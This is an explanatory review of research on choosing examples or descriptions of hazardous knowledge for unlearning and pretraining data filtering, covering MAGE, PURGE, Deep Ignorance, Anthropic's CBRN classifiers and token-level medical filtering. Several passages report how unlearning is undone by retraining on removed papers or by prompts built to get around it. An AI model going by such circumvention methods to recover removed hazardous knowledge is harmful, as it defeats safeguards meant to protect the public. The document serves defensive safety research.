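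The team tested MAGE on eight famous people with Llama-2-7b-chat. The score, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply, was 0.68 before unlearning. With NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, it fell to 0.33 using MAGE's examples and to 0.37 using questions that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia. It stayed at 0.68 when the examples came from just asking the model to write questions and answers about the person. NPO also lowered scores on related people and topics from 0.69 to 0.40, and accuracy on a general trivia test from 41% to 17%. A gentler algorithm did less damage but also removed much less of the targeted knowledge.

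Li, Zhang and colleagues found that factual errors in MAGE's questions had surprisingly little effect on unlearning. They had GPT-4 mark the questions as correct or incorrect, then varied the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%, and unlearning worked about equally well throughout. They suggest that examples need to match what the model has memorised more than they need to be true. Another possibility is that training mostly teaches the model not to produce the person's name, which is the answer to every question in the forget set. False questions would teach this as well as true ones.

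Coverage mattered more. Unlearning weakened when the examples covered less of what the model knew. In a test on invented authors with known biographies, MAGE recovered birthplaces, birth years, prizes and book titles but missed gender and the parents' occupations, which are unlikely to come up through associations between named things. The examples also depend on the model. Llama 3 strongly associated Taylor Swift with her full name, while Llama 2 did not, so a forget set made for one model may miss things that another model knows.

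Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use an even smaller forget set of 50 terms per person. They asked the model a set of existing questions, had GPT-4 pick out names and concepts describing the person from its answers, checked these by hand and kept the 50 most descriptive. Their method, PURGE, then has the model write several answers to each question. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of the terms and 0 otherwise, and training favours answers that score better than the others for the same question.

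On Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of score fell from 0.48 to 0.43 on fill-in-the-blank items, from 0.52 to 0.42 on direct questions and from 0.60 to 0.48 on prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Scores on related people barely changed. NPO made the model forget far more, lowering its score on direct questions to 0.26, but it damaged related knowledge and used about 298,000 tokens of text per person, 22 times as many as PURGE. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the greater forgetting to this fuller forget set. They acknowledge that a missing term can leave forgetting incomplete, that the reward does not directly detect paraphrases, and that the knowledge may still be inside the model.

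### Starting from the name of a field

Most text about a famous person includes their name, but text about a hazardous field has no such label. Much less of the research deals with hazardous fields. Two of the studies on hazardous fields use WMDP.

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* starts from a single word such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini divides the field into 10 subfields and lists 20 points for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, or 800 in all. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each point, and the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters form the forget set. In *From Domains to Instances*, the same model that will be made to forget writes the examples, and the program stops once new text adds little variety.

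Both studies used RMU on Llama 3 8B and compared several forget sets. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Forget set | *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* | *From Domains to Instances* |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| Papers chosen by experts | 27.8% | 28.4% |
| Textbook written by GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 33.0% |
| Web text selected by GPT-4o-mini | 56.7% | 55.8% |
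| Key facts listed by GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Text written by Llama 3 itself | – | 26.5% |

The two studies got different results with the textbook, probably because RMU was tuned differently. Forgetting was stronger in the second study, but the score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by 19 points, compared with four in the first. In both studies, a plain list of key facts had almost no effect on this model. In the first study, the list worked considerably better on another model, Mistral-7B, where the textbook and the expert papers gave the same result, 30.9%.

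In one respect, these results are better evidence of carry-over than the original WMDP experiment, whose biology questions and forget set shared a source. Here, a model wrote the examples from the name of the field, so any overlap with the questions came from covering the same subject. However, nobody counted how many of the answers appeared in the generated text, and RMU's broad disruption may account for some of the drop.

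Variety in the generated text seems to help, at least in biology. When *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* removed the list of points from its procedure, the text became more repetitive and a combined score for forgetting and preserved ability fell from 17.8 to 13.5. In cybersecurity the same change made no difference. The textbook method also did better than real text in one case, with RMU on Llama 3. Using excerpts from the Harry Potter novels cut accuracy on a school mathematics test from 75% to 21%, while using a generated textbook about Harry Potter left it at 73% and removed more knowledge of the books.

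A model's own examples can cover only what it has learned. In cybersecurity, Llama 3's text worked slightly less well than the expert set, leaving accuracy at 28.6%, compared with 26.3%, and *From Domains to Instances* attributes this to the model's weaker knowledge of that field. Such gaps limit unlearning less than the accuracy difference suggests, since a model doesn't need to forget what it never learned. But the examples can also miss knowledge that the model has but doesn't produce when asked in general terms, and this is a problem for unlearning.

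### Starting from the test questions

Sondej and Yang avoided the coverage problem by starting from the facts they would test. They kept only WMDP questions with answers under 60 characters, so that they could separate the answer from its harmless context. They also dropped questions that the model could not answer better than by guessing. This left 144 questions in biology and 203 in cybersecurity. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 simple sentences stating each fact, and Sondej and Yang used three of the 20. Adding more made unlearning worse, probably because the first few were the best.

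In their instructions, Sondej and Yang asked for no unnecessary text. Deeb and Roger's corpus, generated in a similar way, often followed the fact with a remark about the need for care and oversight. An unlearning method trains on those words too, which pushes the model away from ordinary language it needs elsewhere. Sondej and Yang report that leaving out such padding greatly reduced the side effects, though they give no figure for it separately from their other changes. They advise including only text essential to the harm. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit of variety in the textbooks, because the textbooks had to cover a whole field and these sentences each had to state one known fact.

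Unlearning from short sentences may carry over poorly to other wordings. In Sondej and Yang's Paris example, unlearning the fact in English weakened it 54% as much in German as in English and 48% as much in Spanish, but only 16% as much in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. They conclude that a developer would have to repeat the unlearning in other languages.

Like the CleanSlate curator that used the test passages, this procedure requires someone to know in advance exactly what the test will cover. It appears to have done much less damage, but Sondej and Yang capped damage at a 0.1% rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text, and that loss would hardly change if the model forgot harmless facts close to the hazardous ones. They estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than they did. The existing collections consist mostly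 of harmless text, and better ones would take experts a lot of work to build.

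## Filtering biology text with a word list and a trained classifier

Developers can also use the examples chosen for unlearning to decide what to leave out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology papers to build a filter, ran it over more than 400 million documents, and trained language models from scratch on what was left. The examples are harder to use for filtering than for unlearning, because the filter has to recognise the same kind of knowledge in unlabelled text, most of which looks nothing like a journal paper.

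### From papers to a word list

The filter has two stages. A list of 6,178 scientific terms is used to flag every document that contains at least two of them, and a classifier then selects which flagged documents to drop. Looking up words takes almost no computation, and fewer than one document in ten is flagged, so the slower classifier has relatively little text to process. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train one model.

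The list began with 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set. The team held back nearly 5,000 others for tuning and testing. Three steps led from the papers to the list:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, read each paper and extracted technical terms that rarely appear outside scientific writing.
2. The same model judged each term on its own against a written set of categories, and the team kept the terms that it considered relevant to biological risk.
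3. The team compared the forget papers with papers on general biology, and kept a term only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences.

So the list combines both kinds of specification. Every candidate term came from the example papers, and a description helped decide which terms stayed. If the papers had missed a hazardous topic, the terms specific to that topic could not have reached the list, even if the description covered it well.

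On the held-back papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had 98.0% recall and 58.3% precision. When the team added ordinary web pages to the test, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%. The team takes these results as a sign that the filter catches the vast majority of unwanted documents.

The word list's recall on web text is unknown because the team drew the test pages only from those the list had already flagged. The list was therefore bound to catch all 1,027 unwanted pages in the test and to raise a false alarm on all 6,637 harmless ones.

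The same pages give a rough estimate of the word list's precision on web pages. Llama 3.3 labelled about 75,000 flagged pages and classified only 11% as unwanted. By that count, about eight in nine of the list's flags on web pages were false alarms.

### Papers as examples of web pages

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers. A classifier trained on these might miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, news article or exam question on the web, so they tried three remedies.

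One method was to have a smaller Llama model rewrite each forget paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and do the same for a sample of the general biology papers. Another was to add, as examples of harmless material, text that the WMDP team had collected for unlearning cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law. The last was to add the 75,000 web pages, which Llama 3.3 had labelled from a written description.

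The classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called ModernBERT, learned from 198,184 documents.

| Source of the training documents | Unwanted | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP team's collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Experts had chosen fewer than a quarter of the unwanted documents. Language models had written or labelled the rest.

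Nobody knows how much each remedy helped, because the team didn't train versions of the classifier with one remedy left out and didn't report its precision or recall. The only separate figures are for the web pages, and they measure the word list, which none of the remedies changed.

The rewrites may have done little to represent ordinary web text. The instructions for lectures and articles required the model to keep all the technical terminology, so a rewritten paper still contains the words on the list. A page that explains the same idea in everyday language may not contain those words, in which case it would never reach the classifier, which processes only documents the list has flagged. However varied its training examples, the classifier can clear harmless documents that the list flagged but can't identify hazardous ones that the list missed.

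Adding text from other fields made the specification narrower. The WMDP team had collected the cybersecurity text as an example of hazardous knowledge, and here the classifier learned to treat it as harmless. That is reasonable for a biology filter, but the training discouraged the filter from generalizing to another hazard in the same benchmark.

### What the filters removed

The classifier estimates the probability that a text is unwanted. It reads long documents in pieces, and the team dropped a document if any piece scored above 0.0105, or about 1%. They chose this very low threshold because it removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. The same classifier, trained on the same examples, could therefore specify quite different sets of documents for removal, depending on the threshold.

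The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens from a richer mixture that included academic papers, Wikipedia and practice questions. The team compared two main filters:

- The strong filter used the word list alone and dropped everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second.
- The weak filter treated the first stage in the same way but added the classifier in the second, where it dropped 4.96%. The team filled the gap with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

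For more than 90% of their training, then, the two filtered models had the same filter, and it was only a word list.

The team didn't measure either filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have taken a lot of work. They looked at a small random sample of what the weak filter had dropped. It included virology and public health papers, as intended, but also a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a programmer's question about protecting code from copying, and sentences for translation into French. The team suspect that the classifier handled the French badly because it was trained only on English. The filter often dropped news about the pandemic by mistake, probably because such news shares some vocabulary with virology.

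They conclude that both filters probably have high false-positive rates. Even a correct flag can discard good text, because these filters drop the whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and compared them with an unfiltered model that had the same design and amount of training. Before testing the models, they had to deal with a flaw in the WMDP biology questions, which a model can often answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models each scored over 50% when given the four options without the question.

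The team set aside the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly in this way, leaving 868 "robust" ones. They also ran a second test, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. The options were hidden, so the model could not compare them and eliminate the odd ones. Guessing would score about 25% on every WMDP test in the table.

| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
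|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, questions with shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP biology, robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the robust questions, they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The other half could come from knowledge that got past the filter, or from skill at multiple-choice tests that still helped somewhat after the 405 questions were removed. The gap between the two tests makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the first.

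Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering might have removed practice questions, so the team gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the robust questions.

The model trained with the classifier in both stages scored 35.3% on the robust WMDP questions and 25.7% with the options hidden, close to the model trained with only the word list. The extra documents that the classifier let back in evidently taught the model little of what WMDP tests, as we would expect if most of the list's flags were false alarms.

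General ability hardly changed, even though the word list had removed nearly a tenth of the text. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But their tests might not detect a loss of harmless biology knowledge. They measured that knowledge separately with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP. A filter with many false alarms would probably do the most damage in those two subjects, and RMU had also done badly on harmless virology.

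It is also hard to tell from the scores whether the filter carried over to facts its examples didn't contain. The team built the filter from only some of the forget papers, so a similar drop in scores on questions based on those papers and on questions based on the rest would show that it did. But the WMDP team never published which question came from which paper, so nobody can make the comparison.

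Finally, these were weak models. The team stopped training the unfiltered one soon after it passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. On the robust questions, it scored 43.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scored 64.6%. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones the filter left in, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

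### How long the ignorance lasted

To test how well the filtering would hold up against someone with access to the weights, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than any earlier study that they knew of had reported in detail. The filtered models learned from the papers but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. The team call the filtered models resistant in this sense, and don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training text.

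For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's processing of unwanted text. It had matched or beaten filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but a small amount of retraining on the papers brought the knowledge back. Retraining on Wikipedia articles that contained none of the expert-chosen material also undid circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that was still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had never learned most of it.

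In the 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues also retrained a filtered model on the 80,000 removed documents with the highest classifier scores. In 150 million tokens of training, these documents restored less of the knowledge than the expert-chosen papers did. One reason may be that even the highest-scoring documents contain a good deal of irrelevant text. Another is that the test questions came from the expert-chosen papers, which makes those papers unusually good preparation. The team expect that an attacker with everything the filter had removed would do better.

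They also tried using the examples to teach the models falsehoods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrote the forget papers to fill them with errors, and the team mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The team guesses that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

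Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler approach. They filtered out text about medicine in general and regularly interrupted training on the remaining text with gradient ascent steps, which make a model worse at predicting the unwanted material. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This suggests that developers can get more out of examples of unwanted text by training against them than by only leaving them out.

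O'Brien (2026), lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, now gives much more weight to the fact that filtered models can still use hazardous information in the prompt, and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. In 2025 the team argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because an attacker could use the tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time, and that the arrival of agents that can carry out long tasks weakens it. On this view, filtering keeps models from learning the material, but it isn't enough protection for a model whose weights are public, and filtering will become less effective as models improve.

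### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has had less consistent results with toxic text, such as insults and abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at identifying it. This may matter later, when a developer trains the model to behave well.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the idea by adding text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, to a clean collection of web pages. The more 4chan text the models were trained on, the more toxic their output became. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic than the others. The researchers also found a clearer representation of toxicity in these models' activations, which presumably made the steering more effective.

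*Safety Pretraining* (2025) is the other study behind this idea. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both studies found that filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Both therefore suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

If that were true of dangerous science, filtering could be counterproductive. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it applies only to tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, which require no particular information. Scientific facts are precise, and the researchers suspect that a model learns such a fact from a small part of its training data and has no other source for it once that part is removed. They note that *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* had also found durable effects with scientific knowledge, in much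 smaller models.

They tested half of this hypothesis on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text with toxic and harmful material removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one kind of adversarial prompt. Circuit breaking, which had been fragile in the biology experiments, worked well here.

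These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't isolate the difference between knowledge and tendencies. The biology models were four times as large, weren't trained as chat assistants, and used a different filter. One test measured correct answers, while the other mainly measured compliance. To separate these explanations, someone would have to filter the same training data for a body of knowledge and for a tendency, then compare the resulting models. The team warns against assuming that findings from such small models extend to large ones.

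It is also unclear whether precise knowledge comes from a small part of the data. Jha and colleagues found a single song's lyrics scattered across many documents unrelated to music. The biology filter's success doesn't answer the question, because a word list that drops one document in twelve can remove even fairly widely scattered knowledge.

### A borrowed target

The hypothesis is about what filtering can achieve once a developer has decided what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged in their August 2025 preprint that they avoided that decision by adopting WMDP as their target.

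The WMDP papers supplied all the candidate terms for the word list and, counting the rewrites, 90% of the classifier's unwanted examples. The test questions and the text for retraining also came from them. If the WMDP experts had overlooked a hazardous topic, it would be missing from both the filter and the test, so the scores wouldn't show the gap.

The team adjusted the written instructions for labelling web pages until Llama 3.3's judgements agreed well with the labels they already had. This makes sense if those labels are right, but it means the written description wasn't an independent check on them. The description could extend the experts' examples to new kinds of text, but was unlikely to correct them.

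## Six filters compared at Anthropic

In August 2025, the same month as the *Deep Ignorance* preprint, Chen and colleagues published a study on keeping information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of the training data for Anthropic's models. They tried several filters for recognising such text, some based on a written description and others on labelled examples. Their study is the most direct published comparison of the two approaches in data filtering, although they trained models with only three of the filters.

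### Where the scores come from

Every method gives each document a score for harmfulness, but they differ in where the score comes from.

| Method | What specifies the hazard | What scores the document |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A written constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | Labelled harmful and harmless documents | A small language model |
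| Holdout loss | Harmful documents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Labelled harmful and harmless documents | A simple model of words and word pairs |
| Named-entity matching | A list of names | A text search |

The fine-tuned classifier uses a far smaller model than the prompted one. Chen and colleagues refer readers to Sharma and colleagues for the details of its training. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from a constitution, so the fine-tuned classifier's training examples were probably based on a written description too.

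Holdout loss compares how well two models predict the same text. One is an ordinary base model, and the other is a "canary model" specialised in harmful text. The measure is perplexity. If a model gives a text *x* of *n* tokens the probability *p*(*x*), then

perplexity = *p*(*x*)^(−1/*n*)

and a lower value means a better prediction. A document counts as harmful if its perplexity is much lower under the canary than under the base model. A canary trained on beekeeping manuals would have an advantage on a page about smoking a hive, but not on a football report. The team built the canary in two ways, either by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in the prompt of a model that Anthropic hadn't trained to refuse. The method needs no labelled examples of harmless text, because the base model stands in for ordinary writing.

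FastText learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of harmful documents. It needs orders of magnitude less compute than even the small language model, but it largely ignores context. Named-entity matching needs even less compute. The team compiled a list of names that call for extra caution, and the filter scores each document by the density of those names.

Chen and colleagues refer to six methods but number only five. They also tried a second prompted classifier, with a constitution about a different aspect of CBRN weapons. Counting either this classifier or the second canary separately makes six methods, and counting both makes seven. The sixth is probably the second prompted classifier, because they list "Prompted CBRN classifiers" separately from the prompted constitutional one in their summary of the models they used.

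### A test made of exam answers

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It produced the harmless documents by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. A version without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. The team didn't test the list of names because they had designed that list to catch only some of the harmful content.

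This test was probably easy because every document answered an exam question, whereas a real corpus also contains lecture notes, news reports and long reviews with one relevant paragraph. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, since the same model generated and classified the documents.

As with the beekeeping filters, precision would be far lower on rare material. If half the test documents were harmful and each classifier's precision equaled its recall, then in a corpus with one harmful document in 1,000, fewer than 3% of the documents either classifier flagged would be harmful. A usable filter would need a much stricter threshold, and the classifiers might rank differently at that threshold.

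### What the chosen filter achieved

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents, which rules out less training data as the cause of any difference between them.

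They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, a medium-sized model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they compared how far each model was above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction because the filtered model's lead over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Its accuracy fell by about 9% relative to the unfiltered model's. If they used all 1,681 of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, the filtered model gave about 49 fewer correct answers.

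The 33% figure is imprecise because the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for both accuracies. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction has a standard error of five to six percentage points, so filtering almost certainly had an effect, but its size is less certain.

The calculated reduction also depends on the baseline. A filter can't remove the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP's biology questions. If shortcuts alone had let the Anthropic models score 28%, filtering would have removed 51% of their accuracy above that level. By the original formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 46% reduction on the full set of biology questions. However, that model scored 52.8% without filtering, and the two studies used different data and questions, so the percentages don't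 show which filter was better.

The team also measured harmless abilities. For general knowledge, science and mathematics, they used the same kind of relative score. For prose and computer code, they used

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

so that 1 again means no change and a 2% rise in perplexity gives 0.98. At the chosen threshold, none of the five scores fell significantly. Four of them also held up across the other thresholds, while the mathematics results were too noisy to show a consistent effect.

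The score for harmless chemistry and biology is the most informative of these, because excessive filtering did most of its damage there. It suggests that the filter did not just remove science in general. But a model that scored under 34% on WMDP may have had little advanced scientific knowledge to lose, and a stronger model could lose more.

### The best classifier made the filter worse

The team tried two additions to the fine-tuned classifier. One was the list of names, which flagged documents in parallel with the classifier. It didn't consistently improve the balance between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping harmless science. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the text that contained those names. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* had mostly worked without a classifier, so there was more text left for it to catch.

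The other addition was the prompted classifier, used as a second step. This two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. The rise could be chance, since a change of 6% or 7% in the relative score would be within one standard error if the error margins were similar to those above. The loss of the benefit is harder to attribute to chance, because the fine-tuned classifier clearly lowered the score by itself.

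The prompted classifier is expensive to run, so it presumably checked only the documents that the small classifier had flagged. If so, it could return documents to the training data but couldn't catch harmful text that the small classifier had missed. If it had returned only a few documents, the two-step filter should have worked about as well as the small classifier alone. The prompted classifier therefore seems to have returned many of the documents that helped models answer WMDP questions.

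*Safety Pretraining* combined a prompted and a fine-tuned classifier in the opposite way, giving each text the higher of the two scores to catch as much unsafe text as possible. A prompted classifier that is too lenient then doesn't reduce recall, because it can't lower the combined score. Part of Anthropic's result may therefore come from how it combined the classifiers.

### Why the ranking changed

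Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. The other is that harm is too nuanced to define easily in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides good evidence that classifier scores can fail to carry over to new kinds of text. Fomin used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers on the activations of four language models to detect harmful or manipulative prompts. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. AUC was 8 to 16.5 percentage points higher when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts than when they came from a dataset the classifier had never seen. Between 28% and 44% of the classifiers' most important features were shortcuts tied to particular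 datasets.

A classifier's test score seems to be a better guide to how well it filters when the test documents resemble the corpus being filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested its classifiers on documents from the same collection of web pages that it filtered, and found that classifiers with better scores filtered more effectively. These were trained classifiers, so the result doesn't show how well a prompted one would have done.

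The difference between the test documents and the corpus explains why the F1 scores were unreliable, but not why the prompted classifier in particular did worse. The prompted classifier had no training examples whose quirks it could have learned, but the fine-tuned classifier did. If language models wrote those examples, they probably resembled the synthetic test documents more than the web, so we would expect the move to real text to hurt the fine-tuned classifier more. One possible explanation is that harmful material was less concentrated in the real text. A direct answer to a hazardous question is easy to recognise as a violation of a constitution, while a long document containing the same fact may look like ordinary science.

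The explanation based on nuance is weaker if the fine-tuned classifier's examples came from a constitution, because its knowledge of what counts as harmful then came largely from a description too. Turning the description into examples may have helped, since the model that wrote them had to interpret general rules in many specific cases, and the small classifier could learn from those interpretations. But that benefit would come from working through a description example by example, and wouldn't be evidence that experts' examples contain something a description can't express.

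The prompted classifier also used a much larger model, which should have helped it understand both the constitution and the documents, so its poor result is surprising. But we can't tell how a small prompted model or a large fine-tuned one would have done.

A third possibility is that the prompted classifier applied the constitution correctly and WMDP measured something else. WMDP's questions cover only proxy knowledge, and a constitution about weapons might permit much of the ordinary science that helps a model answer them. A cruder classifier that reacted to the general subject would remove more of this science and so lower the score further. The team read samples of text flagged as harmful and found that they matched what it intended to remove, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, it doesn't report how many samples it read or which filter had flagged them.

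The experiment shows that adding this prompted classifier to this fine-tuned one, as a second step, eliminated the filter's effect on WMDP, but it can't show whether description or example is the better specification. Comparing them would require filtering the same corpus with each alone, using models of the same size and removing a similar amount of text. The team never trained a model on data filtered by the prompted classifier alone, and they report neither the constitutions they used nor the share of documents each filter dropped.

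### Later work

Other researchers have mostly focused on the finding that filtering works. O'Brien welcomed its agreement with *Deep Ignorance*, which used different methods, but found both results hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites the two studies as evidence that filtering can weaken a model in one field while leaving its abilities in others largely intact.

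There has been less research on whether better classifiers make better filters. Glarou and Jaggi, who combined filtering with training against medical text, did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier. They also used the classifier to define some of their test data, and acknowledge that the test and the filter might therefore share blind spots. Chen and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by measuring knowledge with WMDP's questions, which didn't depend on their filter.

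Some newer methods change what training does with the labelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model so that knowledge of an unwanted field collects in a dedicated set of weights, which a developer can then remove. When used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method balanced forgetting and general ability better than filtering, and it also did better when some labels were wrong. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate module that a developer can switch on for trusted users. Two Anthropic researchers took part in this work, but the company calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. The modules learn from text that someone has already identified as sensitive, so the method still needs a specification.

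Chen and colleagues suggest an alternative that would not use a classifier. Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributes to a model's answers, so a developer could remove the documents that most improve its answers to a set of hazardous questions. Those questions would specify what to remove, and a document's wording and subject would matter only through their effect on the answers. Documents on a hazardous topic that the questions didn't cover could stay in the training data.

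## Removing medical knowledge with imperfect labels

The filters that Chen and colleagues compared kept or dropped whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens instead, which lets a filter remove one hazardous paragraph and keep the rest of the document. They also deliberately added errors to their labels to test how accurate a specification has to be.

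The researchers removed medical knowledge as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous abilities but large enough to learn some medicine. These models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models were supposed to keep all other knowledge, including biology, the subject closest to medicine.

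### From a description to a label on every token

Rathi and Radford began with a written definition of medicine. It included symptoms and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology, and excluded psychiatry, public health, pregnancy, healthcare policy and everyday mentions of parts of the body. They based these boundaries mostly on the topics in the medical exams they would use as tests, so the exams determined much of what they tried to remove, as the test had in *Deep Ignorance*.

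Text with a label on every token hardly exists, so they had to make some. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. The labels came from four steps:

1. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, such as "references to health and medical information".
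3. Claude Sonnet 4 judged from each description whether the feature was medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted them poorly, the researchers had 600 left.
4. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of the 600 features very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them at all, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical and not just "catheter".

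Running Gemma over a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a classifier that needs less compute. This classifier uses two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, because a word like "virus" may be a medical or a computing term depending on the words on either side. On web pages, its F1 score against the autoencoder's labels was 0.894.

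The classifier learned from example tokens that were selected using features, which were themselves selected using a description, so nobody picked the examples one by one. The judge in step 3 saw only descriptions of features, so one misleading description could produce wrong labels throughout the sample. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the labels contain systematic errors, but they hoped the classifier would learn the general pattern without copying every mistake.

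### Filtering tokens instead of documents

They filtered tokens in two ways. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. For comparison, they trained a document classifier on the same sample, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4.

Whole documents are too coarse a unit for filtering medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical, so dropping them also removed a lot of harmless text. The token classifier found medical tokens in all but 23% of documents, so at least 59% of documents stayed in the training data with some medical text in them. Models can learn from such small amounts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

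The main measure is a compute slowdown. It uses the model's loss on medical articles, which is lower the better the model predicts them:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. An unfiltered model would need less than a seven-thousandth of the training to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

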